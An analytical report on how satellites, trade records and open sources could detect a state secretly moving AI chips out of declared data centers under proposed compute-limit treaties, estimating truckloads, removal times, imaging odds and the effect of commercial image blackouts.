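# Detecting the Concealed Removal of AI Hardware with Satellites and Open Sources

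## Why the removal of AI hardware matters to a compute restriction

A compute restriction limits how much artificial intelligence (AI) computing hardware a party may hold, or what it may run on that hardware. Researchers have drafted several such restrictions for states to adopt by treaty. A state that signed one could break it by removing chips from a building before inspectors counted them and reinstalling them at a site the inspectors did not know about. This breach is concealed relocation, the movement of restricted hardware from a known or suspected site without the notice the rules require.

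Other states could look for a concealed removal from outside. Satellites photograph data centers, trucks have to come and go, cooling equipment gives off heat while the machines run, and companies leave permit and trade records. It is hard to say whether these signs are enough to tell a concealed removal from a delivery, a repair or an upgrade, and nobody has publicly documented a data center emptied to evade a compute restriction. What people know about concealment therefore comes mostly from nuclear and chemical weapons inspections, and what they know about data centers mostly from studies from 2025 and 2026.

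### Chips, racks and data centers

An AI chip is a processor designed to do many multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the work of training an AI model, which means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, and of running it afterwards. Technicians mount several chips in a server, stack servers in a cabinet called a rack, and fill a data hall with rows of racks. A data center is one or more of these halls, together with their electrical supply and cooling plant.

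A facility with many AI chips needs a large electrical supply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the draw of one H100, an AI chip sold by the American company Nvidia, at 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock.

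Chips differ in speed, so an owner could get around a rule that only counted chips by swapping old ones for new. Drafters count in H100-equivalents instead. Scher and colleagues define this unit as 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in a 16-bit number format, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. A chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one H100-equivalent, so nobody can tell how much computing power has left a building just by counting the boxes.

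### Why the proposals limit hardware, and at what size

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. They would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. People can, however, calculate the number of operations in a training run beforehand, and more operations have generally produced more capable models.

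Hardware is also practical to limit, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips that few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, point out that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced logic chips.

A compute restriction weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year, which is partly why they want restrictions on research. If the trend continued under an agreement, a batch of chips too small to matter at signing could become important a few years later.

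Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Four cover verification methods without specifying the size of the limit. The other four, all from 2025, give numbers: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Some limits apply to the total operations in a training run and others to the speed of the hardware.

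| Proposal | Training run banned above | Training run monitored or licensed above | Hardware speed banned above | Hardware speed monitored or licensed above | H100s that reach the training ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none given | 16 H100-equivalents | about 120 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | none given | about 1,200 |
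| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100) | about 120,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000) | about 120,000 |

The H100-equivalents come from dividing by 989 trillion, and they would change if a proposal counted operations in another number format. The last column is calculated from the training rate that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, which is half of the chip's top speed in an 8-bit format.

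How much hardware a cheat would have to move depends heavily on where the limit is set. If a party secretly removed 1,000 of the 100,000 H100s at a declared site (one that its owner has reported to the verifying body), it could use them to finish a training run prohibited under the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues in about 12 days. Under *A Narrow Path*, the same chips would pass the licensing threshold in about four months but would need some 32 years to reach the ban. To reach the ban in four months, the party would have to remove all 100,000 chips.

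A single rack-sized system, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, exceeds the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because few private individuals own that much hardware (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) and because 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the amount of compute at which training is banned. They concede that clusters this small would be difficult to find.

None of these limits was in force as of late November 2026, and the reported talks between the United States and China did not cover limits on computing power. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would begin a dialogue by November. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, describes it as a channel for warnings about serious incidents and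 an exchange of practices for testing models. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) dates the agreement to 19 November, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it.

### Three ways to break the rule

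A state that wanted forbidden computing power could build a secret site and fill it with chips that had never been registered, perhaps bought from smugglers. It could leave some of its existing chips out of its first declaration. Or it could remove chips from a site that it had declared or that other states already suspected.

These breaches pose very different problems for an outside observer. A secret site has no known address, so the search may cover a whole country. Chips missing from a declaration may never move, and can stay in a building that the owner describes as a warehouse or an ordinary data center. Concealed relocation, by contrast, starts at a known site. The observer can point a satellite at the building in advance to learn what a normal week there looks like, and removing the chips requires people and vehicles at the site for as long as the job takes.

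Formally, a false declaration and a removal differ only in timing. Scher and colleagues propose giving each party 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to register all its clusters above the limit, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Parties would have to give 14 days' notice of every planned transfer of AI chips and get approval for it. Broken chips would count as working ones until the agreement's technical body had arranged certification of their destruction, so a party could not account for missing hardware by claiming it had been scrapped.

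If a state trucks the racks out of two halls on day 60 and omits them from the register it files on day 120, it has made a false declaration. If it instead registers the racks first and trucks them out on day 130, it has removed declared hardware. A satellite image of the loading dock could look the same in both cases.

It could also look the same in a third, innocent case. During those first months the draft requires many owners to move chips, because clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents have to go into larger facilities that inspectors can monitor. Trucks full of AI servers would be travelling lawfully, with the verifying body's approval, during the period when a cheat would most want to move hardware illegally. International inspectors are supposed to accompany all major transfers, which would help with the approved shipments. An observer who knew the approved schedule could at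 least ask about a truck that was not on it.

Owners may be tempted to move chips before the agreement enters into force. Doing so breaks none of its rules until then, and an owner who expects a treaty has months of public negotiation in which to act. Scher and colleagues want states to gather intelligence on each other's clusters during that time, to compare with the declarations. They also propose sending personnel to the major data centers on the agreement's first day, supported by aerial surveillance, to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. They do not estimate how many chips might have left by then.

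Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing newly made chips into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. This division makes it easy to overlook removal. They argue that if new chips are under control, the search for hidden ones is needed only when the agreement begins, because no chips can enter unmonitored channels afterwards. But this assumes that chips stay where inspectors found them. If a batch leaves a declared hall and becomes hidden capacity, the search has to start over, this time for a smaller target that someone is deliberately hiding.

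Scher and colleagues would presumably answer that cameras and resident inspectors prevent concealed removal. That may well be true once both are in place at every site. Sensitive sites are harder to protect, because Scher and colleagues allow for less physical access by foreign inspectors at some of them, and a state would probably find it easiest to move hardware without explanation at a military data center.

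### Following the chips or watching the buildings

Scher and Thiergart are among the people who have worked on verification in most detail. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), they argue that verifiers should track AI chips from the factory onward rather than depend on detecting data centers. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their work repeats the advice.

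Scher and Thiergart give three reasons, and the one most relevant to satellites concerns detection. Developers are getting better at spreading a single training run over many distant sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use twenty data centers with 5,000 each, and a state could easily pay for the split even if it raised the cost by 30 percent. Each site would draw around 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. They use an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity in 2023. They think a state that had the chips could probably hide each cluster.

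Scher and Thiergart also suggest that monitoring AI chips would be simpler than inspecting every medium-sized data center. An agreement on AI concerns AI chips, and most data centers had none when they wrote. More than 80 percent of the electricity that data centers used went to other work, according to a 2024 figure that is probably out of date after the building boom since then. Inspectors would end up asking for access to classified government networks only to confirm that no AI chips were there. Monitoring the chips is feasible because fewer than twenty fabrication plants produce what they require.

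This is a good argument about where to start but a weaker one against remote observation. Scher and Thiergart do not really use it that way, since they conclude that agreements would benefit from monitoring both data center construction and chips. Many existing chips have not been traced to an owner. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and, as Koopmanschap and Barten report, could trace 15.7 million of them to their owners. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown parties. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of these but still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips each.

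Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. The facilities that Epoch had identified held about 3 million chips, only 15 percent of the total. Epoch was looking only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with police powers and access to sales records would do much better. These measurements are of real data centers, but most owners in that market were not trying to hide them. Nobody has published a comparable test against a state that was trying to hide its data centers.

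The gap in the records means that counting can't detect every concealed relocation. An inspector can find that a registered chip is missing by comparing a count with the register, but removing a chip that was never registered creates no discrepancy. The only evidence of its removal may be that somebody saw trucks at the building.

The chips now in use also cannot reliably report their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe designs in which a chip would prove its rough location by how fast it answered signals from servers around the world. The proof depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Until better hardware exists, their method for tracking chips relies on inspectors to count them and security cameras to show whether they leave. This is also a way of watching buildings, though from the inside, and it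 cannot show whether chips were removed in the weeks before the cameras were installed.

Scher and Thiergart are pessimistic about finding a data center that nobody knows of, and their reasons apply fully to the place where secretly removed chips end up, but not to the declared site they came from. A large declared site is conspicuous, its address is on file, and analysts can collect images of it for years before any chips are removed. Remote observation could therefore fail to find the destination and still give good grounds for asking what was taken from the declared site.

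### What chips leave behind

Nuclear inspectors can find physical traces of material that has been removed, but chip inspectors probably could not. Uranium and plutonium shed tiny particles when people process or handle them. An inspector can wipe a wall or ventilation duct with a cloth, and a laboratory may find particles on it long after the material is gone. The mix of isotopes can even indicate how the material was made.

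Nobody has described a comparable residue for AI chips, which are solid, finished objects inside closed servers. An empty data hall would show that computers had stood there. Heavy power connections and pipework for liquid cooling would suggest dense, modern machines, and the size of the electrical supply would put a rough ceiling on their number. But an inspector could not swab the floor to learn which chips had been in the room, how many there were, or when they were removed.

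Serial numbers partly make up for this. With a complete earlier register, inspectors could identify each missing chip, which is impossible with uranium powder. But the numbers leave with the hardware, and they do not help with chips that the owner never registered. The remaining evidence is mostly what someone recorded at the time, such as an image, a gate log, a meter reading or a witness account. Inspectors can still find nuclear traces months after a removal, so gaps between satellite images are likely to matter much more for chips.

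## How much there is to move when a data hall is emptied

A satellite can record a removal only if it passes overhead during outdoor work, and most of the work happens indoors. Server makers' service manuals describe how to disconnect and drain a machine, but they cover repairs to single racks, so the sequence below is an inference from them, not a record of a real move.

### From shutdown to the road

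The operator first stops the computing jobs and cuts the power. Lenovo's *Remove manifold*, a guide to taking out the pipes that carry coolant through a rack, starts with disconnecting every power source. Once the power is off, the cooling equipment outside the building has less heat to release, which may show in thermal images.

Next, technicians removing a GB300 NVL72, a recent rack with 72 AI chips, would have to shut off the coolant and probably drain it. Liquid carries away about 90 percent of the rack's heat, according to Lenovo. Older air-cooled machines don't need this step. Lenovo's *Remove the manifold in rack*, which covers an ordinary water-cooled server, calls for two or more people to switch off the unit that pumps the coolant, close the valves and pull off the hoses. In Lenovo's *Remove the manifold in row*, technicians let coolant out through a bleeder valve.

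All of this takes only hand-portable equipment. The tools in Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* for the 72-chip rack include five-liter coolant containers, a cordless pump, an air compressor and a nitrogen cylinder. Lenovo ships the racks filled with pressurized nitrogen instead of water, and an owner who wanted to reuse them would presumably do the same. The waste liquid would also add little traffic. If each of 550 racks filled a 30-liter container, the total would be 16.5 cubic meters, less than one truckload, and the owner could leave it in the building.

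According to NVIDIA's *Hardware*, which describes the similar GB200 rack, copper cables inside the rack link its 72 chips to each other, so those cables can stay in place if the rack moves whole. Technicians still have to unplug the power feeds and the network cables. The GB300 version sold by the server maker HPE has eight power feeds. Each of the GB200 rack's 18 compute trays has four ports for the network that connects the racks, so a crew clearing 550 racks would have to unplug nearly 40,000 network cables if every port were in use.

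The crew can also pack the machines inside, using lifts, pallets and straps. The machines come into view only at the loading dock, and an enclosed dock could hide even the crates. The trucks still have to drive to and from the building, and analysts may be able to count them in images.

### The truckload calculation

Suppose an owner wants to remove 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 9 percent of the estimated 1.11 million at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site by computing power that Epoch AI covers.

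If the hardware is a few years old, it may consist of DGX H100 servers with eight H100 chips each, and the owner would have to move 12,500 servers. Each weighs 130.45 kg bare and 170.45 kg in its packaging (NVIDIA, 2024). The bare servers would weigh about 1,630 tonnes in total, or a little over 80 loads of 20 tonnes. In their original packaging they would weigh about 2,130 tonnes and need 107 loads, so careful packing could add a quarter to a third to the traffic.

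NVIDIA rates its newer GB200 NVL72 rack at 720 petaFLOP per second in an 8-bit format (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, NVIDIA normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", which assumes that the chip can skip some of the work and doubles the nominal rate. Halving 720 and dividing by the H100's 1.979 petaFLOP per second gives 182 H100-equivalents per rack, so the owner would have to move 550 racks. The 16-bit definition that Scher and colleagues use gives the same answer.

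TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* gives the GB200 rack's weight as 1.36 tonnes. HPE lists its GB300 version, which has the same 8-bit speed, at 3,300 pounds (1.5 tonnes) with coolant. At either weight, the job takes about 40 loads.

The next generation is Vera Rubin, also sold as a rack of 72 chips. NVIDIA puts the 8-bit training speed of 40,000 Rubin chips at 700,000 petaFLOP per second, or 1,260 petaFLOP per second for a rack. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a vendor's page, describes that figure as dense, so it does not need to be halved. A rack then counts as 637 H100-equivalents. The only weight available, about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes), is weaker evidence because it comes from a trade blog, Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*.

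| Hardware | Weight of each | H100-equivalents in each | Number needed for 100,000 | Total weight (tonnes) | Loads for 100,000 | Loads for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 server, bare | 130 kg | 8 | 12,500 | 1,630 | 82 | 9 |
| DGX H100 server, packaged | 170 kg | 8 | 12,500 | 2,130 | 107 | 11 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 1.36 t | 182 | 550 | 750 | 38 | 4 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 1.5 t | 182 | 550 | 820 | 42 | 5 |
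| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, counted in 8-bit | 1.8 t | 637 | 158 | 290 | 15 | 2 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, counted in 16-bit | 1.8 t | 291 | 344 | 620 | 32 | 4 |

The loads are rounded up to whole trucks. The rack weights leave out crates, and no row includes the switches and cables that connect the machines throughout the hall.

Moving the same computing power takes fewer trucks with each generation of chips. One H100-equivalent weighs about 16 kg in the older server and 7 or 8 kg in the GB200 and GB300 racks. Removing only part of the equipment would reduce the number of trucks further.

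The size of the latest drop depends on whether the agreement counts 16-bit or 8-bit performance. Rubin's designers raised its 8-bit speed much more than its 16-bit speed, so the last two rows of the table differ by a factor of two. Scher and colleagues would count in 16-bit. But Epoch believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, and by that measure a truck full of Rubin racks would carry more than twice the training capacity that the 16-bit count suggests. Verifiers who planned their monitoring around 32 truckloads might have only 15 chances to see a truck.

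The 20 tonnes per load is an assumption about a large truck and isn't based on any haulier's figure for AI servers. A cautious owner might fill each truck only halfway, which would double the number of loads. The move could also use fewer vehicles than loads, since five trucks could carry 40 loads in eight trips each.

Moving 10,000 H100-equivalents would take four to nine truckloads if the hardware were H100 servers or 72-chip Blackwell racks (the GB200 and GB300), and up to eleven with full packaging. That is little traffic for a large industrial site, but a training run on that much hardware would reach the threshold for the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues in little more than a day. Clearing a site the size of Colossus 2 would take about 420 to 460 truckloads if it held only Blackwell racks.

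### How long the work takes

Published times mostly concern installation. NVIDIA claims in *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* that its own standard cluster design cuts deployment "from months to weeks", but deployment probably includes work that a removal would not need, such as configuring software and testing the network. Hashrate Index reports that assembling a Vera Rubin rack takes about two hours, down from about two days for earlier racks, and that swapping a compute tray takes about five minutes. Assembling a rack is also a different job from disconnecting one and wheeling it to a dock.

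Removal may well be faster than installation, because nobody has to get the system working afterwards. But racks that the owner plans to reuse need careful handling, and the doors, lifts and loading dock limit how many can leave per hour. These figures support only a rough estimate of days to weeks for 550 racks.

The pace of a removal matters more to an outside observer than the total number of loads. Moving 40 loads means about three a day over two weeks or 20 a day over one weekend. To finish in a weekend, the crew would have to bring out 275 racks each day. They can drain, unplug and pack the racks first, so the outdoor part of a removal could be much shorter than the whole job. Four or five loads, enough to carry 10,000 H100-equivalents in Blackwell racks, could plausibly leave within a day.

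### How often operators replace servers

An owner may also clear a whole hall lawfully during a hardware refresh, the routine replacement of old servers with new ones. This involves the same crates and trucks as a concealed removal.

Warranties give only a rough idea of how often operators replace their servers, because a server can keep running long after its warranty ends. NVIDIA includes three years of support with the DGX H100, HPE offers three years of repair on its GB300 rack, and Lenovo lists three-year and five-year warranties for the trays in its GB300 rack. A site with 12,500 DGX H100 servers would send away about 27 loads of old machines a year on a three-year cycle and about 16 on a five-year cycle, not counting the trucks that bring the new ones. Owners probably replace machines a hall or a building at a time, in which case the traffic would come in bursts with quiet years between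 them.

Owners also have a reason to replace servers that still work, because newer ones can do more computing with the same electricity. NVIDIA lists the DGX H100's maximum draw as 10.2 kilowatts, so 12,500 of them need up to 128 megawatts. The same supply could run about 1,060 GB200 racks at 120 kilowatts each, which together would have the computing power of 193,000 H100s. An owner short of electricity could therefore nearly double a site's computing power, provided the hall could take liquid cooling. Under a compute restriction, however, the upgrade would need permission if it took the owner over a limit.

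Repairs involve much less equipment than emptying a hall. Lenovo recommends keeping spares on site equal to at least 2 percent of the compute and switch trays. For 550 racks, that is about 300 trays weighing under eight tonnes in total, which would fit on one truck. An owner could not plausibly explain 40 truckloads as repairs but could explain them as a refresh, so the frequency of refreshes matters as a base rate for judging suspicious traffic.

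### What stays behind

An emptied data center can look the same from above as a full one. Epoch identifies modern AI data centers in satellite images by three features that are normally visible outside the halls: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. An owner who moves the chips elsewhere does not need to take this equipment. It is heavy and built for the site, and the owner will want it again if new machines arrive. If the owner is hiding the move, there is also the risk that a crew dismantling chillers outdoors would attract attention.

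Some of the indoor equipment could stay too, including the pipes and power lines that feed the racks and the coolant distribution units. HPE uses one unit for at most eight racks, so a hall with 550 racks would have at least 69 of them.

In Epoch's cost model, a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to the building, land and utilities. The 550 GB200 racks in the example draw about 66 megawatts, so by this model the owner would remove about $1.7 billion worth of hardware and leave behind about $800 million invested in the building, land and utilities.

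This limits what the usual remote estimates of computing power can reveal about a removal. Epoch counts the cooling units in an image, estimates each unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans, and calculates how much computing equipment the site could cool. Where Epoch had another figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Those checks concern how much a site can support. If the owner emptied the building but left the chillers on the roof, the model would give the same number of megawatts as before. Epoch sometimes adds thermal images from drones, which help show whether a data center is operating.

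Analysts would struggle to estimate the contents of some buildings even before a removal. Amazon's standard data center, for example, has no obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch believes it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, the company's own AI processors. Epoch expects that design to become less viable as racks draw more power.

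## What satellites can see and how often they look

An owner who empties a data center can leave its chillers, generators and substation in place, so an analyst's best chance of seeing the removal from above is an image taken while trucks are outside. The image has to be sharp enough to show a truck, and the company that owns it has to be willing and allowed to release it.

### Optical, radar and thermal images

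An optical satellite photographs the ground in reflected sunlight, in visible colors and the near infrared, so it cannot capture it at night or through cloud or thick smoke. The detail in its images depends on its resolution, the length on the ground that one pixel covers. A large articulated truck is about 16 meters long and 2.5 meters wide. At a resolution of 30 centimeters, it fills roughly 53 pixels by 8, and an analyst can recognize it as a truck. At 3 meters, it is a streak about five pixels long and less than one pixel wide. At 10 meters, it covers less than half the area of one pixel.

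The equipment around a data center is easier to see than a truck's cargo. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, images with 50-centimeter resolution are enough to identify most of it, including rows of backup generators, substations and the wide fans of cooling towers. The small fans on an air-cooled chiller show up clearly only in images with resolution finer than 30 centimeters. The study used optical images of two sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, to follow construction and identify equipment. It did not cover removals, and it leaves radar and thermal images to future research.

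A radar satellite sends microwave pulses to the ground at an angle and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes from many points along the satellite's path to get detail that would otherwise require an impractically long antenna. Trucks, containers and transformers usually return strong echoes because they are metal and have corners, while smooth asphalt reflects most of the pulse away and looks dark. Radar could therefore show that something large and metallic stood at a loading dock, but not its color or markings. A tall building can also hide the ground behind it. Analysts can compare two matching radar images to find ground that vehicles or builders disturbed in between.

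Thermal satellites measure the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so they can help show whether a site's cooling equipment is running, by day or night. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises images with 3.5-meter resolution, each covering 16 square kilometers. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared, and a satellite in low orbit sees any one site for only minutes at a time, so SatVu's promise of data center oversight "24/7, regardless of weather" is marketing. SatVu published it in January, before its second satellite, HotSat-2, launched on 30 March 2026.

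### The main systems

| System | Sensor | Resolution | Revisit interval | Access and cost | What it can show at a data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 | Radar | about 5 by 20 m | 6 days with two satellites, 12 with one | Free | Large structures; disturbed ground, when analysts compare two images |
| Sentinel-2 | Optical | 10 m | about 5 days with two satellites | Free | Site clearing, new roads and buildings |
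| Planet, daily scan | Optical | about 3 m | about 1 day | Paid | Construction; larger changes in parking and storage areas |
| Planet, images to order | Optical | about 0.5 m or finer | about 1 day or less | Paid | Trucks and most outdoor equipment |
| Airbus Pléiades Neo | Optical | 0.3 m | about 1 day | Paid; Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for an image | Trucks, generators, cooling towers |
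| Vantor (formerly Maxar) | Optical | about 0.3 m | 1 day or less at many sites | Paid | Trucks, generators, cooling towers |
| Iceye | Radar | about 0.25 m in its finest mode | about 1 day or less | Paid | Trucks and containers as bright shapes, by day or night |
| SatVu HotSat-2 | Thermal | 3.5 m | depends on a very small fleet | Paid | Warm chillers, substations and roofs |

The revisit interval is the time between two chances to image the same place. Except for SatVu's resolution and the 10 meters for Sentinel-2, the resolutions and intervals in the table are nominal values from before 2026, so a verifier should check them against current specifications. Fleets also change. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) says Planet has more than two hundred satellites, but Litwintschik's *Planet Labs' Open Satellite Feed* (2026) found only 97 still in orbit on the company's public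 list in September. The list may be incomplete, but anyone relying on daily coverage should ask about the difference.

An operator's revisit rate is how often it could photograph a site, but someone usually has to order and pay for each high-resolution image. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent one costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. A daily image of one site would cost about $110,000 a year at $300 an image, or $1.1 million at $3,000. Scher and Thiergart used a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts. Daily images of all of them would cost between $55 million and $550 million a year. A large state could easily pay that, but a university group would have to choose a handful of sites.

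### The chance of one clear image

Let c be the probability that the sky is clear when a satellite passes, T the revisit interval, and D the duration of the outdoor part of the move. If D is shorter than T, at most one pass can fall within the move. If the move starts at a random time, the chance that a pass falls within it is D/T. The sky must also be clear, so the chance of a clear image is

P = cD/T

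If a move takes eight hours, a satellite passes once a day, and the sky is clear half the time, the chance that the satellite photographs the move in progress is 0.5 × 8/24, or about 17 percent.

A longer move may span several passes. The analyst then gets no clear image only if every pass is cloudy, which for n independent passes has the probability (1 − c)ⁿ. The chance of at least one clear image is

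P = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If a satellite passes once a day and each pass has a 50 percent chance of a clear view, the chance of at least one clear image during a two-day move is 1 − 0.5², or 75 percent. For a move lasting a week, it is above 99 percent. Sentinel-2 passes every five days, so it would have only a 20 percent chance of capturing the two-day move in a clear image, and a truck would be too small to recognize in that image.

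The formulas assume that satellites pass regularly, that outdoor work continues throughout the move, and that the satellite operator takes and delivers an image on every pass. They also assume that the owner does not schedule work around the satellites. An owner who knows the pass times could do so, which would lower the odds of detection. The clear-sky probability of 0.5 is only an illustration, and would be higher at a desert site and lower on a rainy coast.

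The weakest assumption is that each day's cloud cover is independent of the previous day's, because cloudy days tend to come together. If each day had a 75 percent chance of repeating the previous day's weather, the probability of two cloudy passes in a row would be 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5 percent, and the chance of at least one clear image over two days would fall from 75 to about 63 percent.

For the same reason, adding optical satellites helps less than it seems to. BlackSky, an American operator, can revisit a spot more than 15 times a day, according to Nextgov's *How AI is turning satellite imagery into a window on the future* (2024). If five of those passes fell within an eight-hour daytime move, and each had an independent 50 percent chance of clear sky, the chance of at least one clear image would be 97 percent. But if the sky stayed the same all day, the chance would be 50 percent, however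 many satellites passed over. Clouds don't block radar. One radar pass a day would have a 33 percent chance of falling within the eight-hour move, and two daily passes would almost certainly cover the two-day move.

Spreading a removal over many short shifts gives the observer more chances to see it. By the truckload figures above, 100,000 H100-equivalents in Blackwell racks make about 40 loads, which an owner could move in ten separate eight-hour shifts of four trucks each. Each shift has a 17 percent chance of appearing in a clear image, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84 percent. An owner of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only one such shift, so the chance stays at 17 percent.

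### Why a clear image may show nothing unusual

A satellite image captures a single moment, so it can miss trucks that come and go. Suppose five trucks serve an eight-hour move one after another, and each stands outdoors for an hour. An image taken at a random time during the move has a five-in-eight chance of including a truck, so the chance of photographing one falls from 17 to about 10 percent. A bigger move is not much easier to spot if the owner spaces out the loads. If forty trucks each spend an hour outside over two days, an image taken in that period would show an average of 0.8 trucks. An enclosed loading dock would hide some of them, although a line of waiting trucks would be easier to notice.

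Even a sharp picture of a truck at the dock doesn't show whether it is delivering or collecting, or what it is carrying. The Federation of American Scientists regards vehicles at a finished data center as weak evidence, since they mostly suggest that staff are there. It cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's late 2024 argument that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a building or the power they use. The Federation is more optimistic than Heim and Pilz about tracking construction, but it agrees that optical images cannot show the hardware indoors.

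Analysts of nuclear weapons have the same difficulty. "We're lucky if we see a vehicle carrying one of those things," the analyst Jeffrey Lewis says in SPIE's *Satellite warriors*. These analysts instead study buildings and patterns of activity, looking for departures from the norm. For a data center, one clear image from the day of the move is of little use without many from ordinary days to compare it with.

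### Archive images and new orders

An analyst who hears in June about a removal in May has to search archived images, because new ones can't show trucks that have already left. Planet's archive is valuable for this because the company photographs most of the Earth's land every day, whether or not anyone suspects a site. Archives of high-resolution images have more gaps, since operators usually take these images only where they have a reason to point a satellite.

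The Federation of American Scientists notes that older images are easier for the public to obtain than new ones, which suits the study of construction. Its history of the data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, uses eight images taken between May 2024 and November 2025, including two consecutive ones 138 days apart. The images were chosen to illustrate stages of construction, so others may well exist. Images this sparse can track a building that takes more than a year to put up, but would be nearly useless for detecting a two-day removal.

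Ordering a new image lets the analyst choose the date and resolution. This helps most when a removal is in progress or when verifiers expect one, such as after an inspection is announced but before the inspectors arrive. Speed matters in these cases, and BlackSky's technology chief told Nextgov that his company runs recognition software on each new image as it comes down from the satellite, while most companies run it on old images. But if the trucks have already left, a new image will probably show a data center that looks the same as before.

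Verifiers would therefore need standing orders for images of each large declared site before they had any reason to suspect it. Those orders would also improve the estimate of what they could miss. Verifiers could count the clear images of the site they had received over the past year and measure the gaps between them, rather than guess c and T.

### When images stop arriving

Governments license satellite operators and can restrict which images they release. The United States has required every American commercial operator to hold a license since 1992. The licenses give the government "shutter control", the power to order a company to withhold images for national security reasons. As of May 2026 the government had never formally used that power, Columbia Journalism Review reports, but it had restricted images in other ways. In October 2001, for example, the Pentagon bought all the available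 capacity of the only commercial satellite able to photograph Afghanistan at high resolution.

During the 2026 war in Iran, a US government request was enough for the satellite company Planet to withhold images indefinitely. The United States and Israel began their strikes on 28 February. On 6 March Planet put a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Within a week it had lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Its customers normally receive images within hours, according to an AFP report published by ETV Bharat, *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026). On 4 April Planet announced that it would withhold new images indefinitely, retroactive to 9 March, and release some case by case. It said the US government had asked all providers to do this voluntarily.

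The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* reports that Vantor told Reuters the government had not contacted it. Vantor had its own controls for parts of the Middle East, which can limit both new orders and sales of existing images. An analyst monitoring a compute restriction could therefore lose access to archived images as well as new ones.

In July Planet reopened access to images of nearly 800 sites in Iran. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian outlet relaying the BBC, reported that limits remained for most of the Middle East, including Israel, Lebanon and Iraq. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) describes a broader restoration and notes that researchers could now use images taken during the blackout to study what states did in that period.

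The data center at Ajman was in the region where Planet delayed and then withheld its images, because the United Arab Emirates is a Gulf state. Planet said it was protecting military forces in a war, and nobody has reported a government restricting images to hide a data center. Even a short delay could seriously weaken a compute restriction. A party that removed 1,000 H100s could finish a training run large enough to fall under the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues in about 12 days, two days before the first picture arrived under a 14-day delay. Images released later could still prove the breach, but the party would already have its trained model.

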